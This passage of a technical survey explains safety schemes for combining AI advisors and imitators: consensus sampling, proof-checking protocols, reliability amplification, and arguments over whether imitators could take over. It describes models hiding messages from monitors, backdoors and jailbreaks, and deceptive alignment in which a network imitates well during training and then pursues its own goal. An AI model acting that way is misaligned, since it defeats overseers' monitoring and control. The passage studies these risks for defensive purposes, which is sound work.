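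In simulated control tasks, Cheng and colleagues used partly trained networks as oracles. When balancing a pole on a cart, the best oracle scored 87 and the worst scored 9. MAMBA learned faster than plain reinforcement learning and than a method that imitated only the best oracle. Adding strictly weaker oracles often helped, but less in the more complex tasks. With a fixed number of trial runs, every extra oracle leaves fewer runs for estimating each oracle's value.

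*Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles* (2023) keeps the same benchmark for oracles whose values the learner can't look up. *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023) deals with situations where all the oracles are bad. A learner that always follows the best oracle would then copy bad advice even after learning to do better by itself, so this method adds the learner's own policy to the set of oracles.

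### Consensus sampling, line by line

Kalai and colleagues use no rewards, trial runs or feedback. They consider harm that nobody can see in the output, such as a message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture. Weighted majority can't protect against such harm, because nobody finds out that the advisor made a mistake.

The method relies on agreement between separately built models. If two of them produced exactly the same long text, we could trust it almost as much as if the safer one had written it, even without knowing which one is safer. Exact matches are far too rare to wait for, but a model can also calculate how likely it would have been to write another model's text. If both models give the text similar probabilities, that counts as evidence in the same way.

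Developers choose two numbers: s, the number of models that they are willing to assume are safe, and R, the maximum number of attempts. For k models and a given prompt, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start an attempt. There can be up to R of them.
2. Pick one of the k models at random and have it produce a complete output.
3. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to this output. Divide the average of the s smallest by the average of all k, and return the output with a probability equal to this ratio.
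4. If the output was rejected, go back to step 1.
5. After R rejections, abstain.

The table shows step 3 for three models and s = 2.

| Probabilities from the three models | Average of the two smallest | Average of all three | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001, 0.001 and 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.3007 | 0.33% |
| 0.001, 0.001 and 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 100% |
| 0.001, 0.001 and 0 | 0.0005 | 0.00067 | 75% |

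In the top row, the third model strongly favours an output that the other two would almost never produce, as we would expect if it were hiding a message. When the algorithm draws this output, it rejects it 299 times out of 300. In the bottom row, the third model gives a harmless output a probability of 0 but can't block it. It could if s were 1, because the average of the s smallest probabilities would then be the minimum.

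The rule cannot distinguish a dangerous output from a brilliant one, so if the third model had found a proof that the others would never have found, the algorithm would reject it just as often as a dangerous output. Kalai and colleagues accept this limitation because a model that produces brilliant outputs the others cannot could also be the malicious one.

### Why the risk stays low

Call the set of unsafe outputs U, and call a model's probability of producing something in U its risk. Theorem 5.2 limits the risk of the whole procedure, q(U):

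$$q(U) \ \le\ R \times \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(U)$$

where p₍₁₎(U), p₍₂₎(U) and so on are the models' risks in order from the lowest. In words, the risk is at most R times the average risk of the safest s models.

The proof starts with a single attempt, where the probability of drawing a given output in step 2 is the average of the k models' probabilities for it. Step 3 multiplies this by the average of the s smallest probabilities divided by the average of all k. The average of all k cancels, so the chance that one attempt returns the output is exactly the average of the s smallest probabilities. For the output in the top row of the table, this is 0.001, and it would still be 0.001 if the third model's probability were 1 instead of 0.9.

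For each output, the average of the s smallest probabilities can't exceed the average over any s models, including the s safest. Summing over all the unsafe outputs, we get that the risk of one attempt is at most the average risk of the s safest models. There are at most R attempts, so the total risk is at most R times that average.

Suppose two of three models each have a one-in-a-million risk of giving an unsafe output, and the third is always unsafe. Picking a model at random would give an unsafe output about a third of the time. With consensus sampling and ten attempts (R = 10), the risk is at most one in 100,000 per prompt. The theorem holds for every possible set U of unsafe outputs at once, so nobody has to define "unsafe" beforehand. But the bound isn't useful if the safest models aren't very safe. If their average risk on some prompt is 5%, then with R = 20 the bound is 100%.

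Kalai and colleagues also bound how much of a hidden message the unsafe models can transmit. Whoever controls those models has no more influence than a person who sees R outputs from the safe models and either picks one or makes the algorithm abstain. Choosing among these R + 1 options can convey at most log₂(R + 1) bits, which is 2 bits when R = 3.

### How often the algorithm abstains

The chance that one attempt returns anything at all is

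$$Z = \sum_{y} \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y)$$

where the outer sum runs over all possible outputs y. The algorithm abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R, which is close to 1 if the models rarely agree.

Kalai and colleagues prove that if more than half of the models are safe, Z is at least 1/s times the overlap of the safe models. This overlap is the sum of the minimum probabilities, as in the minimum rule, but taken over the safe models only, so it equals 1 when the safe models are identical.

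With three models (k = 3), two of them safe (s = 2), consider an overlap of 0.2 between the safe models. For any output, the middle of the three probabilities is at least the smaller of the two safe models' probabilities, whatever probability the unsafe model assigns. The average of the two smallest probabilities is therefore at least half of that smaller safe probability. Summed over all outputs, this makes Z at least 0.1, so the algorithm abstains with a probability of at most 0.9^R, which is 35% for ten attempts and just under 1% for 44. Going from 10 to 44 attempts also raises the risk bound from 10 to 44 times the average risk of the two safest models.

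The argument fails without a safe majority. If two of four models are unsafe and s is 2, the unsafe models can assign a probability of 0 to everything the safe models would produce. The two smallest probabilities for each of those outputs are then 0, so the algorithm never returns them.

Kalai and colleagues prove that no rule can improve on this trade-off in the worst case. Any rule with a lower chance of abstaining must have a higher worst-case risk, measured against whichever s models are safe. A rule that never abstains can multiply the average risk of those models by at least 1/Z, which is a factor of 10 when Z is 0.1.

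### Two small experiments

Kalai and colleagues first tested the algorithm on random strings of 64 bits, with two safe sources and one that hid a message. One safe source made every bit 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the other produced a 1 with probability 0.52, so their overlap was about 0.87. The message had 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 bits, and the algorithm had one to five attempts. They ran 20,000 trials for each setting.

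A safe source produces a given one-bit message by chance half the time, so the algorithm has little basis for rejecting it. It produces a given 16-bit message about once in 65,536 strings. With five attempts, the theorem limits consensus sampling to returning that message in roughly one trial in 10,000, while picking a source at random would return it in at least a third of trials. In the experiments, as the theory predicts, the algorithm suppressed longer messages more strongly and abstained less often when given more attempts.

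The other experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images, with 30 short prompts such as "a lighthouse during a storm". Two of the three sources sampled images from the model in the ordinary way. The third hid a message in images that looked just as ordinary.

| Method | Abstained | Abstentions expected from the formula | Returned a hidden message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source picked at random | 0% | 0% | 33% |
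| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 37% | 50% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 2 | 23% | 25% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 3 | 10% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 4 | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The expected figures follow from the set-up. Both safe sources were the same model, and the third source gave probability 0 to every image except its own, so Z was 1/2. The measured rates are compatible with those figures, given that there were only 30 prompts.

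Kalai and colleagues call the image test a sanity check, and it can't be much more than that, because zero hidden messages in 30 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to 12%. The set-up was also about as favourable as possible. The safe sources overlapped completely, which separately built models would not, and the unsafe source was not built to spread its probability over images that the others might produce.

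### Long texts, repeated use and shared faults

Low overlap between models is the main practical obstacle. Suppose two harmless models write identical text except for optional commas. At each of 500 places, one model adds a comma 60% of the time and the other 40% of the time, independently of the other places. Their overlap is 0.8 at a single place but about 6 in a million for the whole text. If an unsafe third model gives probability 0 to everything the two might write, Z is about 3 in a million. The algorithm would then need roughly 220,000 attempts to answer half the time, and its risk bound would be roughly 220,000 times the average risk of the safe models.

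Real models may do somewhat better, because a good model that has used few commas in the first half of a text will probably use few in the second half. But Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments on copyright protection that found very little overlap between language models trained in the same way. They expect consensus sampling to work better for short, tightly specified answers, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula.

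Designers can also increase the overlap between the advisors' outputs. Kalai and colleagues suggest using a small model that people have good reason to trust. Several large models would each give it a short hint, the small model would write the answer, and the large models would check that the answer was valid. The outputs would overlap far more because one model would write them all. But models built in different ways are more likely to fail independently, so making the advisors more alike also makes it easier for them to share a fault.

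Repeated use weakens the guarantee, because the theorem covers one prompt at a time. Two bits per prompt add up to 2,000 bits over 1,000 prompts, enough for a message of about 250 characters. With 44 attempts and safe models whose risk is one in a million, the bound on risk rises from 0.0044% for one prompt to 4.4% over 1,000 prompts. The theorem also doesn't cover harms that arise only from combining individually harmless answers.

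If all the models would produce an unsafe output, the algorithm returns it as readily as any other. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect their method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, and an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than k − s models. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safety training, and the same jailbreak often works on models from many developers. Shared errors also make agreement less reliable in ordinary use. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), when four language models gave the same answer to a question from GPQA, a set of hard science questions, they were right only 77% of the time.

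### Removing the option to abstain

A system that often returns nothing isn't much use for everyday work. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant, Reliable Consensus Sampling, that always gives an answer. It makes the same R attempts as consensus sampling but remembers every rejected output and its chance of acceptance. If all R attempts fail, a "trace phase" picks one of the rejected outputs:

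1. It makes a shortlist of the s outputs that had the highest chance of acceptance (or all of them, if R is smaller than s).
2. For each output on the shortlist, it adds up the highest n − s of the probabilities that the models gave it, where n is the number of models.
3. It returns the output with the largest sum.

Step 2 ignores low probabilities, so unsafe models can't block a good output by giving it zero probability. But it also favours an output when a few models give it a high probability, which consensus sampling treats as a warning sign.

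Suppose there are three models, s and R are both 2, and the algorithm has rejected two outputs. The models gave the first output probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.9, as in the earlier example, so its chance of acceptance was 0.33%. They gave the second 0.001, 0.0005 and 0, so its chance was 50%. Both outputs are on the shortlist. Their sums in step 2 are 0.9 and 0.001, so the trace phase returns the first, which only one model favours. With more attempts, better candidates can push this output off the shortlist. But if the safe models hardly overlap, their own outputs also have a chance of acceptance close to 0, and the shortlist can't separate them from the unsafe output.

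The paper's risk bound has two parts:

$$q(U) \ \le\ R\,\mu(U) + (1-Z)^R\,\rho(U)$$

μ(U) is the average risk of the safe models, and ρ(U) is the chance that the trace phase returns something unsafe. The paper treats the added part as negligible because (1 − Z)^R shrinks exponentially as R grows, which is true if Z is reasonably large. In the comma example, Z is about 3 in a million, so (1 − Z)^R is still 0.9997 after 100 attempts. Nearly every answer would then come from the trace phase, and the bound gives almost no guarantee that those answers are safe. A better trace phase wouldn't solve this, since Kalai and colleagues' result about rules that never abstain applies to any design.

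The paper's experiments simulated unsafe models by altering the output probabilities of real models, and repeated each test 8,000 times to measure how often the final answer came from a safe model. The column for unsafe models is 100% minus the published percentages.

| Situation | Method | Answer from a safe model | Answer from an unsafe model | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half unsafe | Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
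| | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Half unsafe | Consensus sampling | 15.8% | 11.7% | 72.5% |
| | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 81.5% | 18.5% | 0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Consensus sampling | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
| | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

The paper's claimed fivefold improvement in safety comes from answering more often. With fewer than half of the models unsafe, the share of prompts that received an answer from an unsafe model rose from 7.8% to 17.1%, which is worse for someone who would rather have no answer than a bad one.

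The new method looks better if we count only answered prompts. About 28% of consensus sampling's answers came from unsafe models, compared with 17% for the new method. Under collusion, the figures were about 92% and 32%. However, an answer from an unsafe model isn't necessarily harmful. Consensus sampling mostly accepts such an answer when safe models would also have been fairly likely to give it, and its theorem limits harmful outputs whichever model they come from. The experiments didn't measure harm, so they don't show which method is safer per answer.

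The paper also describes a compromise, in which the algorithm flips a coin after R failures to decide whether to abstain or enter the trace phase. Another version uses feedback. If someone later finds that an answer was unsafe, the system stops using the model that gave that answer the highest probability, at least for similar prompts. In the simulations, about 90% of the models it singled out were unsafe. Like weighted majority, this version can act only after someone has noticed the harm, and a well-hidden message may never be noticed.

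## Arguments over using imitators as a person's advisors

In the schemes so far, a formula combines the advisors' recommendations. A person can instead decide which advice to follow, but a clever enough advisor could fool her. Cole Wyeth, a researcher in the theory of agents, developed a proposal for this situation, Adversarially Robust Augmentation and Distillation, with help from Abram Demski. It uses imitation to copy the person so that the copies can keep judging advice as the advisors get smarter.

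### A person, an advisor and a copy

The proposal starts with a person, called the principal, whose values we would want a powerful system to have. It then repeats four steps:

1. Developers build an advisor slightly smarter than the principal. Early on, this could be another person with access to a language model.
2. The principal consults the advisor under a protocol, a strict set of rules about which questions to ask and which answers to use.
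3. Developers record what the principal does with the advisor's help and train an imitator on the recordings. Researchers call this distillation when the outputs come from another model, as they do in later rounds.
4. The imitator becomes the new principal, and developers return to step 1 with a smarter advisor.

Distillation therefore produces the principals. The advisors can be trained in any way that makes them good at giving advice the principal can safely use.

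Most of the protection against a bad advisor comes from limiting what it can communicate. In the strictest version, the principal chooses one mathematical statement and asks for a proof, which a program checks. The advisor can only succeed or fail, so each question gives it at most one bit of influence. It can still do harm by choosing which proofs to withhold, and Wyeth uses a gamble to show how the principal should allow for this.

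The principal can take $6 or play a game with ten hidden digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The game picks one digit at random and pays $10 if it is a 1. Working out a digit takes more computation than the principal can manage, but the advisor may be able to do it.

| What the advisor proves | Value of the game | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $5 | Take the $6 |
| Seven of the digits are 1 | At least $7 | Play |
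| Five are 1, and it could have worked out the rest | Possibly only $5 | Take the $6 |
| Five are 1, and the rest are too hard even for the advisor | $7.50 | Play |

In the third row, the game also appears to be worth $7.50. But a hostile advisor might have worked out all ten digits and withheld five zeros. Wyeth and Demski call their rule cryptographic pessimism, which means assuming the worst about facts that the advisor could have computed but the principal couldn't.

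The proposal in the last row requires a known limit on what the advisor can compute. Wyeth later added a note to his post saying he now doubts the plan would work, partly because such limits are hard to place on a language model, whose training can store the results of huge calculations in advance. He still thinks the proposal could help theorists make progress. In the original post, he had already put the chance of catastrophic failure at around 25% if everyone did everything right, and he told commenters that most of the mathematics, including the design of the protocol, remained to be done.

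One commenter worried that advisors from different rounds might share a goal and work together against the principal. Wyeth thought this very unlikely because the advisors would come from separate training runs. But models from separate runs can share faults, as the copies of BERT did.

### Can a copy of a person keep learning?

Steps 3 and 4 work only if the imitator judges advice as the person would, including advice on subjects that never came up during the recordings. Wyeth concedes that today's imitators aren't faithful enough, because they don't generalise well enough out of distribution (to inputs that the training data made very unlikely or didn't contain). He expects this to change. The systems he fears most are those that generalise well, so he thinks there is much less to fear if no model ever learns to. If some models do learn, he sees no reason why imitators should lag far behind.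 He gave a similar answer to a commenter who asked how one person could produce enough recordings to cover the situations the imitator would face.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher and research fellow at Astera, replied that the problem may be unsolvable for imitators even if other kinds of AI solve it. If no human had ever played Go, an imitator would have nobody to learn from, but AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, would work just as well. Byrnes thinks that imitation can copy what a person knows at one moment, but not how she works out something new over weeks or months. In his view, a single round of distillation would lose that ability, and later rounds couldn't recover it.

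Wyeth answered that people learn, so a good enough imitation of a person should learn too. Byrnes proposed testing this in chess. Developers would train AlphaZero up to a rating of 2,500, which is grandmaster level, and then train an ordinary network on a record of that whole improvement. The network would then have to keep improving to 3,500, far beyond any human, with its weights fixed. Byrnes feels very strongly that it would fail. Wyeth agreed at first, but when Byrnes explained that he also meant future imitators, Wyeth said they would succeed if they had the same simulator and played about as many games.

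Byrnes also argued that fixing the problem by adding a separate system that keeps updating the imitator's weights would undermine the case for safety, because the result would no longer be just an imitator. For example, if a network learns Pac-Man from people who are nice to the ghosts and then continues to train on the game's score, it will soon stop being nice to them. Wyeth replied that he doesn't want a second objective. His imitator would keep learning because the people it imitates do, much as a language model already learns from the text it is given, but over a longer period.

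In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes restates his case in Bayesian terms. A learner can do only as well as the hypotheses it considers, and he thinks the true hypothesis here is far outside that set, no matter how much text the model can take in. He is in effect denying realizability, which the minimum rule's guarantee depends on. If Byrnes is right, all the plausible models could agree and still be wrong about what the person would have come to think.

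Wyeth's optimism depends on generalisation being a single ability that improves for all tasks together. But a chess program can test a move in an unfamiliar position by playing on, while an imitator in an unfamiliar situation can check what the person would have done only by asking her. AI could therefore improve greatly at new tasks without improving as much at imitation. Byrnes's argument is also incomplete, because the limits of today's networks don't rule out an imitator that could learn over months.

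### Copies of copies

Even a good imitator differs slightly from the principal it copies, and from the second round onwards that principal is itself an imitator. Let d be the total variation distance between successive generations, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. In the worst case these distances add up, so after G generations the distance from the original is at most Gd. With d = 0.01, something the person would never do could have a probability of up to 20% after 20 generations. Random errors may partly cancel out, but a bias that every round of training repeats will not.

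The minimum rule slows this growth if each new imitator has the previous generation on its list of models. Each generation can then multiply the probability of a bad action at a single step by at most 1 + θ, where θ is the probability of a query. Over ten generations, the limit is a factor of about 1.1 if θ is 0.01 and about 1,000 if θ is close to 1. In the discussion of his algorithm, Cohen accepted that the bounds would grow with repeated imitation, though he thought they could be chained together. Another commenter pointed out that after enough rounds the system would be too complex to simulate exactly, so realizability would fail.

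In Wyeth's proposal, drift would also be hard to notice, because each generation has had better advice than the last and so should act differently. If the tenth principal approves a medical treatment that the original person would have refused, it may have understood something that she didn't, or it may have drifted.

Paul Christiano has a related plan that combines many weak agents into a stronger one and repeats the process. In a reply quoted in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, he argues that agents become misaligned because of specific optimisation pressures. He would avoid these pressures both when building the weak agents and when combining them. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that harmless agents might become hostile when combined, but it doesn't address ordinary copying errors, which can build up without any optimisation.

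### Many calls, each with a small chance of failure

Combining agents also creates more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose a procedure makes N calls to an imitator, each call fails with probability p, and one failure ruins the result. The union bound limits the total risk:

$$P(\text{at least one failure}) \ \le\ Np$$

If each call fails with probability p, the probability that at least one of n calls fails can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, np. With ten calls and p = 1%, the limit is 10%. If the failures are independent, the exact probability is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%.

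If the failure rate per call, p, is 1/N for a procedure with N calls, the bound on the total risk equals 1 and guarantees nothing. Independent failures would then ruin about 63% of runs when N is large. To guarantee a total risk below 1%, p must be below 1/(100N), which is one in 100,000 for a procedure with 1,000 calls. If the process is repeated and each generation makes ten calls to the one before, a failure rate of one in a million could grow to 1 after six generations.

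The union bound doesn't require the calls to fail independently. If they all fail on exactly the same occasions, the chance that at least one fails is only p, the failure rate of a single call. So for a given failure rate, correlated errors make a long chain of calls safer, but they make voting less reliable.

### Voting among copies

In 2016, Christiano proposed "reliability amplification" to bring the failure rate back down. His simplest version draws three agents, lets them talk, and asks each to propose an action. Each agent then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the procedure picks at random among those with the most votes.

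Suppose each agent has an independent 1% chance of being bad. At least two of the three are bad only about 0.03% of the time, and Christiano treats those cases as lost. Exactly one is bad about 2.9% of the time, so the result depends mainly on how often a single bad agent gets its way:

| How often a lone bad agent wins | Failure rate of the group | Failure rate over ten calls |
|---|---|---|
| One time in three | 1% | 10% |
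| One time in ten | 0.3% | 3% |
| Never | 0.03% | 0.3% |

The top row shows the result of choosing among the proposals at random, which is no better than using one agent. Voting helps only if good agents can recognise good proposals better than chance.

The calculation also depends on agents failing independently. Christiano gets this independence by assuming that each agent is a separate random draw and that a good agent is safe on every possible input. Three copies of the same trained network would count as one draw. Three different networks may still fail on the same questions, as they would if all three had learned to follow the grass. A commenter noted that the scheme makes failure more likely on questions where agents usually fail. If each of three agents independently has a 60% chance of giving the same wrong answer, the majority gives it 65% of the time. Christiano treats failures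 on particular inputs as a separate problem, which he calls security amplification.

When many different answers are good, the agents must be able to agree on one, or a bad answer may look no more unusual than the rest. A bad agent that is much cleverer than the others could also win arguments it should lose. For a task with many steps, the agents need a shared plan, because otherwise following one agent's first move may leave only that agent able to continue. Discussion also leaves each agent less time to think about the task.

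Christiano's plan therefore alternates between two procedures. One makes the system more capable but multiplies its failure rate by some factor, say 10. The other, voting, divides the failure rate by some factor, say 3, but reduces capability somewhat. It takes about 2.1 rounds of voting to reverse the rise in failure rate from one round of the first procedure, so that round must add more than 2.1 times the capability that a round of voting loses. Christiano thought it quite plausible, but by no means certain, that this condition would hold.

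Independence also matters for combinations of safety methods. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, observe that every method may fail under some conditions. Using several methods as backups for each other helps much less if they fail under the same conditions.

### "No human has ever done that"

Wyeth's proposal relies on the claim that an AI that imitates people probably won't cause human extinction. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025, *AI Magazine*) argues for this claim. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who gained it would then accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation, easy to tell apart from a person. Since an advanced imitator will probably imitate well, it probably won't do this.

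Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments against their claim. In one, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an imitator that can simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan. The worry is that this inner planner would try to gain control over people because that is the best way to reach its goals. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planner only outputs a plan. It might work out which emails would get a factory to make computers, but no computers get made unless somebody sends them. The imitator needs the plan only to predict what a person would do.

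Another argument adapts a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on deceptive alignment. In this scenario, part of the network has its own goal and knows that it is in training. That part makes the network imitate people well so that training won't alter it, then pursues its goal once the system is in use.

Cohen and Hutter object that predicting human actions doesn't require a belief in a future beyond the next adjustment of the network's weights. They also doubt that the deceptive part could survive training. Another part of the network has to work out what a person would do, and the deceptive part merely approves the result. Something that always answers "yes" would do this equally well, so training should tend to replace the deceptive part or put its weights to better use. Similarly, they argue, a network that learned to identify both pictures and music would get worse at identifying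 music if it then trained only on pictures. They admit that their argument isn't conclusive and that it depends on the network's design.

### Planning without human limits

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that imitating people almost correctly could be dangerous. A flexible model with a preference for simple explanations should learn roughly how people make decisions, including how they plan, but it probably won't learn this exactly. For instance, a person might plan only a limited time ahead, while the model learns to plan as she does but without that limit. The model could then seek power or resources to achieve its goals.

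Krueger lists some reasons why this might not happen. Small mistakes in imitation may be harmless, and developers could restrict the model to types of policy that don't plan. He says he is very uncertain how much the problem matters.

Cohen and Hutter reply that a model has to explain all the recordings. An optimal planner would try to take over the world to make sure it reached its goal, and no person has ever behaved like that. A model that predicts human behaviour in most contexts and optimal planning in a few would be more cumbersome than one that predicts human behaviour throughout. If a small change would make a model fit the data better, an advanced learner will probably find it.

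This is a good reply if the recordings contain situations in which the two kinds of planner would act differently. If a clerk has never had access to her company's bank account, "she is honest" and "she takes whatever she can get away with" may predict the same behavior at work, and neither description needs an exception for the bank account. But people pass up small advantages all the time, and recordings of them doing so would count against a planner that takes every advantage.

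A commenter named Matthew raised a similar objection when Grilo (2024) posted the preprint on the Effective Altruism Forum. He pointed out that no human has taken control of humanity because no human has been able to. We have no data on what people would do with that much power, so the claim about imitators is an extrapolation. A defender of the paper replied that most people have little desire for ever more resources, that they gain power gradually, and that many imitators would exist at once and limit each other. Matthew agreed that imitators are probably safe, but mainly because he doubted that they would have enormous power. He expected that at least one person in ten would take $10 trillion without others' consent if they could get away with it.

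Even a perfect imitator would copy people's faults. A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* shared the concern that humans may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, in which case faithful copies wouldn't be either.

### What "a good imitator" assumes

The claim that "a good imitator would not do that" can mean two things. If a good imitator is one that acts as the person would in every situation, the claim is true whenever the person wouldn't do it, but somebody has to show that training produces such an imitator. If a good imitator is one that makes few errors on held-out recordings, developers can check that it is good, but it doesn't follow that it would act as the person would in a new situation. The same argument would have implied that Pomerleau's network was safe at the bridge, because no competent driver would have swerved there. A commenter on Krueger's post noticed this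 gap in a version of the argument where a second model is used to tell the imitator from the person. Somebody would still have to show that the second model also works in new situations.

Cohen and Hutter can fairly reply that Pomerleau's network was tiny and that their paper is about advanced imitators. Their conclusion is also narrow. An imitator that generalises badly could swerve at a bridge through a single mistake, but it would need a long series of skilful actions to gain control over humanity, and it will usually fail in clumsier ways. Their argument therefore gives more reason to doubt a deliberate takeover than to trust an imitator's everyday judgement, and a person who relies on an advisor also needs protection from ordinary bad advice.

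The argument also covers only imitators. Cohen and Hutter regard systems trained to plan for long-term reward as a serious danger, so their argument doesn't show that language models are safe after further training on a reward.

Arguments like these can reveal a faulty inference or show what a safety claim depends on. They can also give conditional results, such as how reliable each call must be if a procedure makes 1,000 of them. But developers have to measure how often a given imitator fails, how much it changes from one generation to the next, and whether three copies fail together. This can take a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below one in 100,000, developers need about 300,000 independent tests without a failure, and the tests must resemble the situations the imitator will face in use.

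## Experiments with driving and robot control

When an imitator drives a simulated car or moves a robot arm, researchers can count how often it fails at its task. They can also change one thing about a scene, such as the position of a cup or the shape of a junction, and run the same policy again. This way, they have found two kinds of failure that more recordings of the same sort don't fix. They have also measured how well current robot policies handle changed scenes, and whether disagreement within an ensemble gives a useful warning.

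### More information, worse driving

Extra information can make an imitator worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two imitators that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard masked out. The light and the brake nearly always go together in the recordings, so the first imitator learns to brake when the light is on, and its error on the recordings is low. When it drives, the light comes on only after it brakes, but it waits for the light before braking, so it may drive straight at a pedestrian. The second imitator can't see the light, so it has to react to the pedestrian, and it drives well.

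In this failure, called causal confusion, the imitator treats something that merely accompanies the demonstrator's action as its cause. Spencer and colleagues give another example, a car that keeps braking because it braked a moment ago.

De Haan and colleagues tested the effect on five tasks. In MountainCar, a car must rock its way out of a valley, and in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot must move forward. The other three were the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task they trained two imitators with the same network design on the same demonstrations. One also received the demonstrator's previous action, which in the Atari games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. The other saw the original screen in the Atari games, and received random noise in place of the previous action in MountainCar and Hopper.

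Both imitators reached an error close to zero on held-out recordings. With more demonstrations, the imitator without the extra information approached the demonstrator's score. The imitator with the extra information either needed many more demonstrations to do so or never did. In Pong, it played worse than the other imitator despite having a lower error on held-out recordings.

De Haan and colleagues also report results that Wang and colleagues obtained in a driving environment built on the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The extra information was a history of the car's own positions, which a driver would expect to help. The imitator with the history predicted held-out actions better than the one without it (0.83 against 0.99 on a measure where lower is better). But it drove about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though the margins of error on the collisions were wide.

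The remedy of de Haan and colleagues is, in effect, to consider many hypotheses about what one demonstrator is reacting to. They first compress each image into a short list of features, 30 for Pong. The demonstrator might be reacting to any subset of these, so there are 2^30, or about a billion, candidate policies. A single network learns them all by training with randomly chosen features hidden. To find the right subset, the learner either tries candidates in the environment and favours those that earn more reward, or asks the demonstrator what to do in the situations where the candidates disagree most.

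Trying candidates worked after tens of runs in MountainCar and Hopper. Asking the demonstrator also helped in those two tasks and took far fewer queries than DAgger. To reach a similar reward, DAgger needed hundreds of queries in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. Asking didn't help in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the demonstrator is an imperfect guide to the score. They also tried using the network with all the features visible, which amounts to blending the candidates instead of choosing one, but it did clearly worse.

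Later methods get the missing information from other sources. The method in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) needs no test runs during training because it is built on the assumption that the misleading cue is the previous action. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the engineers' ability to choose the situation in which each run starts. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where the human demonstrator was looking. If a driver looks at the pedestrian and not at the dashboard light, these records show which of the two matters. An ordinary recording of images and actions doesn't include this information.

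### A demonstrator who can see behind the doors

An imitator can also fail because its demonstrator knows something the imitator can't find out. Weihs, Jain and colleagues show this in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* with a game called Poisoned Doors. In a version with four doors, the first has a code lock and hides a reward of 1. The code is always the same, but the player has to discover it by trial and error. The other three doors are unlocked. One, which changes from game to game, gives a reward of 2, and the other two each give a penalty of 2.

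The demonstrator knows where the 2 is and always opens that door. The imitator doesn't know, and in the recordings the demonstrator opens each of the three unlocked doors equally often. The best imitation is therefore to open one of them at random, which loses 2/3 per game on average. The imitator never tries the lock, because the demonstrator never did. Someone who admitted not knowing the order could learn the code and earn 1 every time.

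Weihs and colleagues call the difference between the two policies the imitation gap. They prove that, with a flexible enough model, training leads to

$$\hat{\pi}(o) = \text{average of } \pi^*(s) \text{ over all situations } s \text{ that look like } o \text{ to the imitator}$$

where π* is the demonstrator and o is what the imitator can see. More recordings only make this average more precise. DAgger's extra labels don't help either, since they come from the same well-informed demonstrator. In the experiment, the imitation methods, DAgger among them, scored −0.59. Plain reinforcement learning scored 0, because it never found the code.

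Averaging can also make an imitator wander back and forth. Weihs and colleagues describe a corridor with the goal at one end. The demonstrator can see the goal and walks straight to it, but the imitator sees only the adjacent squares. The demonstrator goes left in half of the recordings and right in the other half, so the imitator steps left or right at random until it sees an end. If there are 21 squares on either side of the start, the imitator takes an average of about 400 steps to get within sight of an end and about 420 to reach the goal. Walking to one end and turning back if the goal isn't there would take an average of 41. In a two-dimensional version of the task, imitators learned better policies from demonstrators whose field of view was closer to their own.

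This is a practical problem because engineers often use a program that has information the learner lacks as the demonstrator, as Ross and colleagues did for Super Mario Bros. Weihs and colleagues propose to imitate only where imitation is possible. They train a second output of the network only to copy the demonstrator. The main policy imitates where this output confidently predicts the demonstrator's action, and learns from reward elsewhere. This method scored 1 on Poisoned Doors. When a simulated robot had to reach a given point in a building, the method succeeded 77% of the time with imitation alone, 79% with reinforcement learning alone, and 88% with the two combined in this way. When the robot had to find a named type of object, the combined method succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 14% for imitation alone and 32% for reinforcement learning alone.

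### Robot arms in new rooms

The most encouraging results on new situations come from real robot arms. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) draws on more than 40,000 demonstrations, recorded with hand-held grippers, and more than 15,000 tests. In one task, the robot picked up a bottle, poured water into a mug and put the bottle on a coaster. In another, it placed a computer mouse facing forward on a mouse pad. Testers scored each step out of 3, and a policy's final score is the share of possible points it earned. Policies took turns in random order to make testers less likely to favour one.

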